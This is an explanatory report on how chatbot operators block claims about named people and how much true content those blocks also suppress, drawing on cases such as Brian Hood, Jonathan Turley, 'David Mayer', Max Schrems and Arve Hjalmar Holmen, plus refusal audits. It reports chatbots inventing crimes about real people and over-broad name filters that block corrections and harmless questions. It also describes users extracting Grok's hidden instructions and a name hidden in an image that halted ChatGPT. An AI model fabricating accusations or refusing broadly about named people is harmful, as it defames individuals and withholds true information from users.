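# Blocking One Claim About a Named Person: How Much True Content Filters, Refusal Training and Unlearning Also Suppress

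## What does it mean to block one claim about one person?

Chatbots sometimes give false answers to questions about real people. A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces a plausible continuation of the text it receives, and a plausible sentence about a person can include a crime they never committed. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, describes a hypothetical user who asks for a law professor's criminal convictions and receives a made-up list. Something similar happened to the Australian mayor Brian Hood, according to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞. Hood said in 2023 that ChatGPT had described him as convicted and jailed in a bribery scandal that he had in fact reported.

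A person in that position wants the company to stop the chatbot from making the claim, and the company may have a legal reason to comply. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Volokh, in *Large Libel Models*, argues tentatively that a plaintiff might meet even this standard if someone had notified the AI company of a particular false output and it refused to act.

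Suppose Anna Berg, a fictional accountant, testified as a witness at the fraud trial of her former employer, and the court convicted him. A chatbot now tells people that the court convicted her. "A court convicted Anna Berg of fraud" is the target claim, the one statement about a named person that the operator wants its system not to produce.

### What surrounds the claim

Much other text resembles the target claim in its words, subject or meaning. The table lists this content from most to least similar, and its last column assumes that the claim is false and that Berg wants it blocked for that reason.

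| Content | Invented example | A precise block should |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the claim | "Berg served time for her part in the fraud." | stop it |
| Denials, corrections and news reports about the false claim | "No court ever convicted Anna Berg of fraud. She was a witness." | let it through |
| The true fact that she testified | "Berg gave evidence about the company's accounts." | let it through |
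| Her other biography | "Berg qualified as an accountant in 2004." | let it through |
| Other people with the name Anna Berg | "The botanist Anna Berg studies mosses." | let it through |
| Other people's fraud convictions | "The court convicted Berg's former employer." | let it through |
| Harmless text that merely contains the name | A short story whose heroine is Anna Berg | let it through |

The list of possible paraphrases is open-ended. Simple ones include "Berg served time" and a translation into Finnish. A bare "Yes" also asserts the claim if the user has just asked whether the court convicted Berg. An insinuation such as "Berg was lucky to get only two years" conveys a conviction without mentioning it.

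Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, sued Facebook over a user's defamatory comment and asked for the removal of equivalent comments as well. The EU Court of Justice's press release on the case, *EU law does not preclude a host provider such as Facebook from …* (2019), sets out the conditions on which a national court may order this. The message must remain essentially unchanged, it must contain the elements that the injunction specifies, and the differences in wording must not force the company to make an independent assessment. "Berg served time for her part in the fraud" would probably meet those conditions. The insinuation about two years probably would not, because somebody has to work out what it implies. IRIS Legal Observations reported that Facebook and digital rights activists called equivalent content "a vague concept" that could severely restrict expression. The ruling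 concerns companies that store other people's posts, so it is at most an analogy for a chatbot, which composes its own sentences.

Denials raise the opposite difficulty, because they can use almost the same words as the target claim and mean the reverse. "No court ever convicted Anna Berg of fraud" contains every word of the claim except the opening article. Attribution is not a reliable test either. "According to a blog, a court convicted Anna Berg of fraud" is literally true if such a blog exists, yet it leaves the reader believing the falsehood. Under English defamation law, merely passing on what someone else said has long been no excuse. The official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* (2013) call this the repetition rule, and explain that the statutory defence of truth depends on the imputation a statement conveys. A news report that says the blog is wrong conveys a different imputation,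 so a precise block lets it through.

A German case shows such a correction in practice, though its subjects were companies. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had linked two related publishers to subscription scams. During the dispute, different overviews began to appear for the same search terms, expressly warning users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. According to the judgment of the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), these later texts were no longer part of the dispute. They still put the publisher's name close to an allegation of shady dealing. The court determines what a statement means from its wording and then its context, as an unprejudiced and sensible reader would understand it, which a list of forbidden words cannot do.

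Namesakes make this harder. Suppose a second Anna Berg, a broker, went to prison for fraud. The sentence "A court convicted Anna Berg of fraud" is then false about the accountant and true about the broker, and only the surrounding conversation can show which of them it refers to. Confusion of this kind can also produce the false claim in the first place. The overviews connected the publishers with the other firm, but the Munich court found that none of the linked pages did.

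Two ways of drawing the boundary follow from the table. Claim-level blocking stops only statements that assert the target claim, in whatever words. Entity-level blocking stops everything that mentions the person, usually by matching the name. An entity-level block on "Anna Berg" removes the claim in its plainest form, but it also removes the correction, the testimony, the botanist and the short story. Collateral suppression is the loss of true, permitted content as a side effect of blocking a target claim.

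Over-blocking means suppressing content that should pass, and under-blocking means letting the target claim through. A crude block can do both at once. For example, a filter on Berg's name blocks text about the botanist but still passes "The accountant who gave evidence at the trial later went to prison for the same fraud."

### Why the boundary depends on the reason

Falsehood is only one reason to block a claim. When the reason changes, some of the content in the table changes sides.

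The limits of a block on a false and defamatory claim depend on what is true. The notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* say that a defendant need not prove every word, only the substantial truth of the "sting". In Berg's case, the sting is the claim that she was convicted. If a chatbot gives the wrong month for her testimony, it has not made the statement she complained about, so the block should ignore the mistake. Corrections are valuable because a user who has heard the rumour elsewhere may ask the chatbot whether it is true. If a court did convict Berg next year, the operator would have to lift the block.

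Now suppose the statement is true but private, for example that Berg was being treated for depression during the trial. It can't be corrected, because a denial would be a lie. A news report about the leak spreads the secret further, so the second row of the table changes from "let through" to "stop". Even a refusal needs careful wording, because "I can't discuss Anna Berg's depression" reveals the secret. It is also unclear whether a ban on the precise statement should cover a vaguer one such as "Berg was unwell that spring", which reveals less and intrudes less. For true statements that invade privacy, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated whether an injunction extends to less informative and less intrusive statements as a separate question in BGH (2018). The question hardly arises for the false claim that Berg was convicted, because "Berg had some trouble with the law" is also false.

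A model can also produce private facts that nobody recorded. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained without a certain person's data. When a user supplies a few public details about that person, the model combines them with patterns learned from similar people and infers something sensitive about the person's health. Anyone who wants to protect Berg's medical history must therefore decide whether to block correct guesses too.

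Privacy law sometimes restricts one way of finding information without removing the information itself. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", a search engine may have to drop links from the results for a person's name. Bogen and colleagues point out that the Court of Justice did not necessarily require deletion of the underlying data, and that it limited the duty to the search engine's versions for EU member states. A page about Berg's illness could therefore disappear from searches for her name but still appear in searches for the trial.

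When a court bars a claim, the text of its order defines what is blocked. The company no longer has to decide whether the claim is true, but it does have to decide whether a new sentence falls under the order, which may be just as hard. In the Munich case, one of the publishers asked LG München I to bar ten claims, and the court barred eight, including the claims that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and that it kept changing its name. Google objected that the request did not specify which search queries it covered, but the court held that referring to the overviews actually shown was specific enough. The order therefore bars specific statements about the publisher and leaves Google free to publish anything else about it.

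A block's boundary also includes where it applies. The CJEU held that EU law does not prevent a worldwide injunction against a host such as Facebook, within the limits of international law. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026), the Munich court declined to confine its injunction to Germany. An operator may therefore have to block a sentence in one country that it may lawfully show in another, or block it everywhere.

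Each breach of the Munich order can cost Google up to €250,000, but the order sets no penalty for saying too little. A company under such an order that doubts it can block only the prohibited claim has an obvious reason to block more than the court asked for.

Politically unwelcome claims do not fit this pattern. If Berg's evidence embarrassed a minister and the government wanted chatbots to stop mentioning it, the target would be the true fact that she testified, which every other reason for blocking would leave alone. News reports about the censorship are likely to be unwelcome too, and entity-level blocking may suit the government. A filter can then be precise, stopping exactly what its operator wants stopped, even though everything it suppresses is true. Precision is always relative to a target, and somebody has to justify the choice of target separately.

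### Where a block can act

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. To write an answer, the system splits the text so far into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. During training, the developer adjusted the weights so that the model got better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. If "convicted" often follows "fraud trial" in that text, the model may also give "convicted" a high probability after Berg's name, even if no document made that claim about Berg.

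The model's weights contain no separate record for Anna Berg. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly locate a single piece of information among a model's parameters, so deleting it is unlike deleting a row from a database. The operator can instead intervene at several points.

The earliest place to block a claim is the user's prompt. An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, so its decision can't depend on the model's answer. It may block "Did a court convict Anna Berg?" even though the model might have correctly said no. It may also let through "Who went to prison after the trial?", and the model might then wrongly name her.

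The next method is a standing instruction, or system prompt, which the operator adds to every conversation and the user normally does not see. The operator could write, "Do not state that a court convicted the accountant Anna Berg of fraud," and could add or remove this sentence without changing the model. Like any other text in the conversation, the instruction shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so it cannot guarantee that the model will withhold the claim. It also puts the claim itself into the model's input every time.

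A developer can use training to block a claim in two ways. The first is to take documents out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is very expensive. Bogen and colleagues sharply distinguish this, which is removal in the strict sense, from suppression, which leaves the information in place and tries to keep it out of the answers. Removal may satisfy a person who objects to the use of her data, but the model may still produce the information. For example, a model that never encountered a certain phone number may generate it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. If the model made up Berg's conviction, no document contains it, so the developer has nothing to remove. The second way is refusal training, which teaches an already trained model to decline certain requests. The developer shows the model example questions about Berg with the desired replies,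 and hopes that it will also decline other wordings of the claim but still answer other questions about her.

In unlearning, the developer changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces chosen knowledge, without training a new model. Many writers now use the word for output filters too, which Bogen and colleagues find questionable because a filter doesn't change the model. Even after successful unlearning, a chatbot with web search can repeat the rumour about Berg if it fetches a page containing it, because the page's text becomes part of the prompt.

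The last point at which the operator can block the claim is the finished answer. An output filter is a separate program or model that checks an answer before the user sees it and can stop or replace it. It may be as simple as a search for the string "Anna Berg" or as elaborate as a second language model that judges whether the answer asserts her guilt. This is the only point at which the actual sentence exists, so a filter here could, at least in principle, tell the accusation from its denial. However, Bogen and colleagues point out that the operator may have to keep the information in order to filter it out. That is fairly harmless for the false conviction, but in the case of Berg's depression it means that the company indefinitely stores the information she asked it to forget.

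Developers rarely rely on one of these points alone. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* explains that a model may have learned to refuse a request while filters also check its inputs and outputs. These layers were built mainly to prevent misuse, where an extra refusal often seems to do little harm. In Anna Berg's case, each added layer raises the chance of blocking both the false claim about her and its correction. A user who asks about her and gets no answer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible.

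## What happened when companies blocked claims about real people?

The best-documented blocks come from commercial chatbots and search engines, whose operators publish little about their filters. Outsiders learned of these blocks by testing names, from complaints to regulators, and from brief statements by company spokespeople. This evidence can show that a certain name or question stopped an answer, but it is much weaker evidence of why.

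### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

The earliest known case involves Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as jailed for bribery. He gave OpenAI 28 days to correct this. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and by mid-2023 ChatGPT was breaking off whenever "Brian Hood" came up. Willison (2024), under the same title, wrote that Hood settled out of court, while another account says he dropped the case in February 2024. Neither mentions a court order. OpenAI apparently chose on its own to block Hood's whole name, although he had complained about only one claim.

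In spring 2023, Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, learned that ChatGPT had produced a story in which someone accused him of sexual harassment. Turley (2024) writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that nobody had ever accused him of this, that the trip to Alaska on which the harassment supposedly happened never took place, and that he had never taught at Georgetown, where the story placed him. ChatGPT had also cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley did not sue, and he says that OpenAI never contacted him. For more than a year, people who asked ChatGPT about him got an error message.

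Few people noticed that ChatGPT blocked certain names until late November 2024, when users found that it could not write "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how it would begin an answer, delete the text and display "I'm unable to produce a response". The chat then ended. Social media users soon found other names with the same effect, including Jonathan Zittrain, who studies internet governance at Harvard Law School; David Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC; and Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer and data protection expert.

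Ars Technica concluded that a hard-coded filter in the ChatGPT product stopped the text on its way from the model to the user. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error appeared even when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. The prompt did not contain the name itself, so something was probably checking the answer. The block also seems to have been specific to ChatGPT, because the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, or in the Playground, a site where developers test them.

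This explains why the API was unaffected, and it also limits how much the block helped the people concerned. A filter of this kind doesn't change the model's weights. If the model still tended to invent a harassment story about Turley, another chatbot built on the API could have shown it to users.

#### What disappeared with the names

In ChatGPT, the filter blocked almost everything that a precise block would have let through. Users could not get an answer that named Hood and said he had exposed the bribery. Anyone who asked whether the rumour about Turley was true got an error, when a short "no" would have helped Turley. The filter also blocked answers about Faber's and Zittrain's work, although nobody has pointed to a false claim about either of them that might have justified a block.

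The filter on "David Mayer" stopped ChatGPT from answering questions about anyone with that name, whichever David Mayer it was meant for, if any. One was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 at 94. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used the same name as an alias, and as a result the professor had payments frozen and travel plans thwarted in his last years. Many people online suspected that the block protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. He told The Guardian that he had not requested it, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild".

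The block also affected people who weren't asking about any David Mayer. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have ChatGPT sort the class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type inside a picture of a mathematical equation. When ChatGPT processed the picture, the session stopped, and a user would not have known why. A website owner could presumably have hidden the name in a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. News coverage of the blocks was also likely to trigger them, because every article about the six names contained them.

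#### What is known about the causes

OpenAI explained only one of the six blocks. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The Independent reported in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* that the name worked again by Tuesday, 3 December 2024, but the other five still produced errors. About those five, a spokesman told The New York Times that the company did not comment on individual cases, and that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy".

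| Name | What came before the block | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | He threatened to sue over the false bribery claim | Strong inference: OpenAI agreed to filter the claim, and the block appeared soon afterwards |
| Jonathan Turley | He publicly described the invented harassment story | Inference from his complaint |
| Guido Scorza | He wrote about using EU privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted | Inference from his post |
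| Jonathan Zittrain | No known complaint or request | Unknown |
| David Faber | No known complaint or request | Unknown |
| David Mayer | No known complaint or request | OpenAI said that a tool had flagged the name by mistake |

Journalists disagreed about how much was known about why OpenAI blocked the names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica claimed to know the reason but offered much the same speculation as everyone else. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the Hood dispute, that it existed to stop false statements about people, and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. He has a good case about Hood, because the dates fit and OpenAI had agreed to act. His case is weaker for the other names, because OpenAI's silence does not confirm his explanation.

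Turley's explanation, that ChatGPT had generated false stories about everyone on the list, goes further than the evidence. Zittrain said that he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him and did not know why it had happened. Under Turley's theory, ChatGPT should also have blocked the name of Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but it answered normally when Ars Technica tested his name. 404 Media tested another idea, that the filter covered writers whose work The New York Times cites in its copyright suit against OpenAI. The suit cites both professors, but other cited writers' names produced no error.

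The six names were probably never the complete list. Ted Rall, an American political cartoonist, reported in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* around April 2025 that his name had the same effect. He had written a newspaper article in 2023 about false statements ChatGPT made about him. He says that ChatGPT refused or gave a wrong answer when someone asked who had won one of his prizes or written one of his books. A reader who tried his name first got the error and then, on another attempt, a normal biography, so the block may have been inconsistent or already being removed. It is unclear whether OpenAI still blocks any of these names in 2026.

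### The birth date that OpenAI said it could not correct

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint did not name him, but Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. He had asked OpenAI to stop the chatbot from producing the wrong date, and according to the complaint the company told him that this was impossible. OpenAI reportedly said that it could not block the date without also affecting other information about him.

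If that report is accurate, OpenAI conceded that the only block available to it was wider than the claim. That concession applies to the tools OpenAI had, or was willing to use, in 2024. A program that looks for a name and a date in the same sentence is not hard to write. But Schrems wanted a correct answer or none, and if one wrong date is blocked, the model may produce a different one next time. A block that works has to stop every date of birth except the true one, in every format, and the operator needs to know the true one. It is easier to stop all answers about Schrems, or at least all answers about his birth. No public report describes a block that OpenAI applied to him.

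A settled complaint from the Netherlands shows why OpenAI did not simply look up the error and delete it. The complainant had asked for a copy of all personal data about them in the training material. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. OpenAI searched for the complainant's verified address, found nothing, and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The complainant did not respond again, and the regulator treated the matter as resolved. An email address is easy to search for because it is unique and always written the same way. A wrong birth date for Schrems is neither, and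 a model can produce it even if no training document contains it.

The Schrems complaint has moved slowly. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024. In June, OpenAI answered Schrems's request for access to his data, though noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September, the Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the file had reached a complaint-handling unit of the Irish regulator, which supervises OpenAI in the EU. In autumn 2026, about two years and five months after the complaint was filed, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending. No authority has yet decided whether OpenAI's reported answer was lawful.

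### An invented murderer in Trondheim

ChatGPT made a far worse claim about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen of Norway who has never held public office or been accused of a crime. When he asked it who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian authority in March, points out that the story also contained true details. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to the real one.

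The murders, the trial and the sentence are false, but Holmen's home town and the number of his children are true. This affects how broad a block should be, because a correction has to separate the true details from the false ones within a single paragraph. Holmen may also prefer that a chatbot say nothing about his children, but that would be a concern about privacy rather than accuracy.

In its complaint, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to "fine-tune" the model, meaning to train it further, until it produced accurate results about Holmen. Those requests were aimed at the false statements, but noyb also asked for a much broader interim measure, a temporary limit on the processing of Holmen's personal data. Read literally, that limit would cover his home town as well as the murder claims, and the quickest way for OpenAI to comply might be another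 hard stop on a name.

The false story about Holmen stopped appearing in new answers without OpenAI having to block it. When he first complained, he got what noyb calls a template answer. OpenAI then released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web, and Dawn (2025) carried noyb's statement that the chatbot no longer identified him as a murderer. The original conversation remained available through its link, and noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily check that, because a correct answer based on retrieved web pages reveals little about what the model would produce without them.

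No report describes any loss of true content in Holmen's case, and there may have been none. OpenAI was still reviewing the case when The Decoder wrote about it. The Irish regulator has since taken over as lead authority, and around November 2026 noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending.

### A fix that did not last, and two political cases

In August 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials for many years, asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot about himself. It described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a fraudster who preyed on widows. His name appeared at the top of his trial reports, and Copilot had apparently attributed to him the kind of crimes they described. After a complaint to the Bavarian data protection authority, Microsoft removed the false claims from Copilot's answers, but they reappeared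 a few days later.

Nobody has published what Microsoft changed. Copilot writes its answers with the help of web search, so even if one answer or page is removed, the model can still make the same mistake with other articles. Blocking Bernklau's name would have been more reliable, but it would also have hidden the fact that he was a court reporter, which was the correction he needed. The outcome of his complaint is unclear.

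In September 2025, users who asked Google whether Donald Trump showed signs of dementia got a notice that no AI Overview was available. Comparable questions about Joe Biden did produce AI-written answers. Google said its AI features do not answer every query. Users could still reach articles through the ordinary links, but they lost a summary that might have been careful, such as one stating that no public diagnosis exists and that doctors warn against diagnosing people from a distance. Google may have had a rule about Trump, a rule about the health of living politicians that it applied unevenly, or an automatic system that rated one question riskier than the other. A handful of searches is not enough to determine which explanation is right, and Google has not published the rule that applied.

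In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation and got it to display its standing instructions. One instruction was to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then head of engineering at xAI, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. A few months later, after another unauthorised change, xAI began to publish Grok's instructions.

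This instruction targeted the claim that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation, but it told Grok to discard any source that mentioned the claim. Read literally, it could suppress true content, because it covered a newspaper article that examined the accusation and rejected it, as well as a long report with one paragraph on the accusation and forty pages on something else. Grok could also still make the accusation from what it had learned in training.

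### How wide a block does the law ask for?

None of the legal rules that people invoke in these cases requires a company to suppress everything about a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, with an exception for freedom of expression and information. Both rights apply to particular data, such as an incorrect birth date for Schrems. A company that deletes every mention of him to remove that error also removes a great deal of accurate data.

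It is less clear what the rights apply to inside a language model. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model's weights do not store personal data, so a person's rights apply to the model's inputs and outputs. Later that year, European regulators jointly took the more cautious view that whether the weights contain personal data depends on the model. On the Hamburg view, an output filter that reliably stops the wrong date would be enough. If the weights do contain personal data, a filter may leave the inaccurate data in place, which is also noyb's complaint about Holmen.

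Regulators have not yet settled the question in an individual case about a false claim. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over a range of alleged breaches from ChatGPT's early days, but the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, as OpenAI's law firm WSGR announced.

OpenAI's policy, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, lets people request the removal of information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The company weighs each request against free expression and the public interest. It considers the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information and, for criminal allegations, how the proceedings ended. Because OpenAI applies these criteria to particular pieces of information, the policy is at least formally narrower than a name filter.

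The practical instructions are less reassuring. OpenAI asks applicants to say whether the data is a name, an email address, a phone number or a specific web address, so that staff can locate it quickly. A simple filter can match all of these strings. "ChatGPT claims that I murdered my sons" fits none of the four categories, although the applicant can describe it elsewhere in the form. OpenAI also warns that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts and relies on the evidence it receives. Someone with a court judgment can easily provide evidence, but Holmen would have had to prove that a trial never happened.

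EU law already addressed a similar problem in search engines through the right to be forgotten. Delisting removes only particular links from the results for a person's name, so it is much narrower than ChatGPT's hard stops, which acted on the name in every context and left no answer. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a search engine must delist a page if the person provides relevant and sufficient evidence that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. The person does not need a court judgment first, and the search engine does not have to investigate the facts. OpenAI's policy on evidence looks similar, but a search engine can act on a page with a fixed address, while a chatbot writes a new sentence every time.

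The judgment about the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek and Facebook, case C-18/18, is closer to the problem of new wording because it covers equivalent content. The court said an order against such content should specify details such as the name of the person, the circumstances of the violation and content equivalent to what was found unlawful. It expected the host to rely on automated search tools. An order about Hood would specify his name together with the bribery affair and a statement that he went to prison for it. A filter that blocks "Brian Hood" uses only the name. The judgment does not support such a broad block, but it does not forbid one either, because it limits what courts may order and a company may be stricter in its own product.

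Defamation law, in so far as courts have applied it to chatbots, also suggests a duty to deal with specific claims. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing law can handle such cases without new legislation. It draws on Volokh's work, including the principle that someone who learns that their own online post is defamatory may become liable for leaving it up. By analogy, a company notified of a specific false output would have to deal with that output.

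ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial and did not address whether the company should have blocked the claim. It reasoned that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the statement, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued. A plaintiff whose request the company had ignored would have a stronger argument. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its chatbot. His case might have tested that argument, but the parties settled that summer.

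German courts have gone further in cases brought by organisations and companies. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI because Grok had falsely stated that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. Like the Munich order against Google, the injunction prohibited a particular statement, not all statements about the plaintiff.

### What the cases leave unknown

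Nobody knows how common such blocks are. The known names became public because journalists and curious users tested them, and people mostly test names they have heard of. Hood's block existed for about a year and a half before it became widely known, even though he had been in international news. An accountant whose name was blocked might never find out, and a customer who got an error after typing her name would probably blame the software. Turley's phrase "small group of individuals" refers to the names that people had found. OpenAI doesn't state on its removal request page how many requests it receives or grants.

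The absence of an error also proves little. The false claim that Holmen had been convicted disappeared from new answers after a general change to the product, and the public evidence does not show whether OpenAI also took action specific to him. Someone who tests a name today and gets a sound answer cannot tell whether it came from a precise block, a better model, or a useful page that the chatbot happened to retrieve.

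Several different rules can produce the same visible error. Users would see "I'm unable to produce a response" whether the filter matched an exact name, recognised references to a person, or used a separate model that judged the whole answer to be risky. There is only slight evidence of which rule was used. A reader of Turley's column reported asking ChatGPT about "Prof Turley" and receiving a long biography that spelled the professor's first name "Jonathon". An exact match on "Jonathan Turley" would miss that spelling. But this is one comment on a blog, and the reader had earlier got no answer without logging in, so the account may have mattered more than the spelling.

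Asking ChatGPT why a name was blocked does not reliably reveal the reason. After OpenAI had unblocked David Mayer, ChatGPT replied to The New York Times that it was not sure what had happened. It gave The Independent several possible reasons, including privacy concerns and incomplete data. The model had no evident access to the filter's settings, and it generated a plausible explanation in the same way as it had earlier generated a plausible but false claim about a crime.

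Even the exposed Grok instruction shows only what someone at xAI wanted the model to ignore, not how often the model followed it or which articles it left out as a result. To find that out, someone would have had to ask Grok the same questions many times, with and without the instruction, before xAI removed it.

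## How often do chatbots withhold information about named people?

People discovered the blocks on names such as "David Mayer" one at a time, by chance. Three groups of researchers have since put the same questions to many models and counted the refusals. They used APIs, so their results describe the underlying models better than finished chatbots and would miss a filter that a company adds only to its own chatbot. The audits mostly cover politicians, activists and heads of state, and none covers private citizens such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

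### One question about 2,371 political figures

The largest audit, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), used a single request, "Tell me about" followed by a name, to ask 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel about 2,371 people. These included politicians, diplomats, activists and military personnel, all with Wikipedia articles in the six official UN languages. Each model answered in whichever of those languages it supported, and 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals.

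The researchers call a refusal "hard censorship", whether or not anyone intended it. One example is a reply that an AI model can't talk about political figures like Edward Snowden. The researchers identified refusals in three ways. Some appeared as error messages in the API's records. Others were preset ("canned") refusals, which they recognised because the same wording came back for different people. For the remaining answers, a second language model compared each one with the person's Wikipedia page and classified it as matching, not matching or declining to answer. The researchers treated the answers that did not match, 8.8% of the total, as hallucinations and left them out.

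Refusal rates varied widely by chatbot, language and the person's birthplace. GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, refused 33.5% of requests in Russian and 7.5% in English, almost always with canned text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 0.2% in English and 2.6% in Chinese. DeepSeek refused 5.8% of requests about people born in China and at most 1.3% for any other region. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused 8% of requests about people born in the United States and 0.9% about people born in China. Nearly all of its refusals about people born in the United States were error messages, so a filter outside the model probably caused them. With the adjustable filters off, Gemini refused only 0.7% of requests about this group, but the researchers used a different version of the model for that test, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

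A chatbot can also leave something out without refusing to answer. Noels and colleagues call this "soft censorship", such as describing Joseph Stalin without mentioning the accusations of genocide. To find such omissions, they had another model check every description against lists of international crimes, human rights and UN development goals. The researchers counted it as soft censorship when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned.

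By this measure, GPT-4o left out at least one widely mentioned crime for 9% of the 310 relevant figures from developed countries other than the United States. Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, never refused a request about a person born in China, but in English it left out a widely mentioned crime for three of the nine relevant figures. The sample was this small because the models rarely agreed on accusations against Chinese figures. Wenxiaoyan also writes short answers, and the researchers did not control for length. They acknowledge that their mostly Western panel of models may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models.

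### Requests to criticise a leader

In March 2026, researchers at the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The prompts were more demanding than a request for a biography and concerned leaders, offices, institutions and governments in ten places. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' additional safety filters, sent each prompt five times, in English and from Australia, and collected 13,524 responses.

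Two of the prompts asked for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 34% for Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the authorities enforce laws against criticising those in power. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal. The researchers labelled 1,090 responses by hand and used them to build classifiers that detect refusals. On a separate sample of 390 responses, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

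Those averages mix named people with offices and governments. For three models, the Oversight Board also gives the results for flyers about named leaders. It uses "Claude Sonnet 4" to mean version 4.5.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4: refusals out of 5 | Gemini 3 Pro: refusals out of 5 | Llama 4 Maverick: refusals out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
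| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | not given | 5 | 5 |

A country's laws explain only part of this gap. Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer about Erdogan even though Turkey enforces such laws, and Claude refused four of the five flyers about Lai despite Taiwan's strong protections for speech. Other models showed little or no gap. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the critical material, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests for the freer places and 24% for the others.

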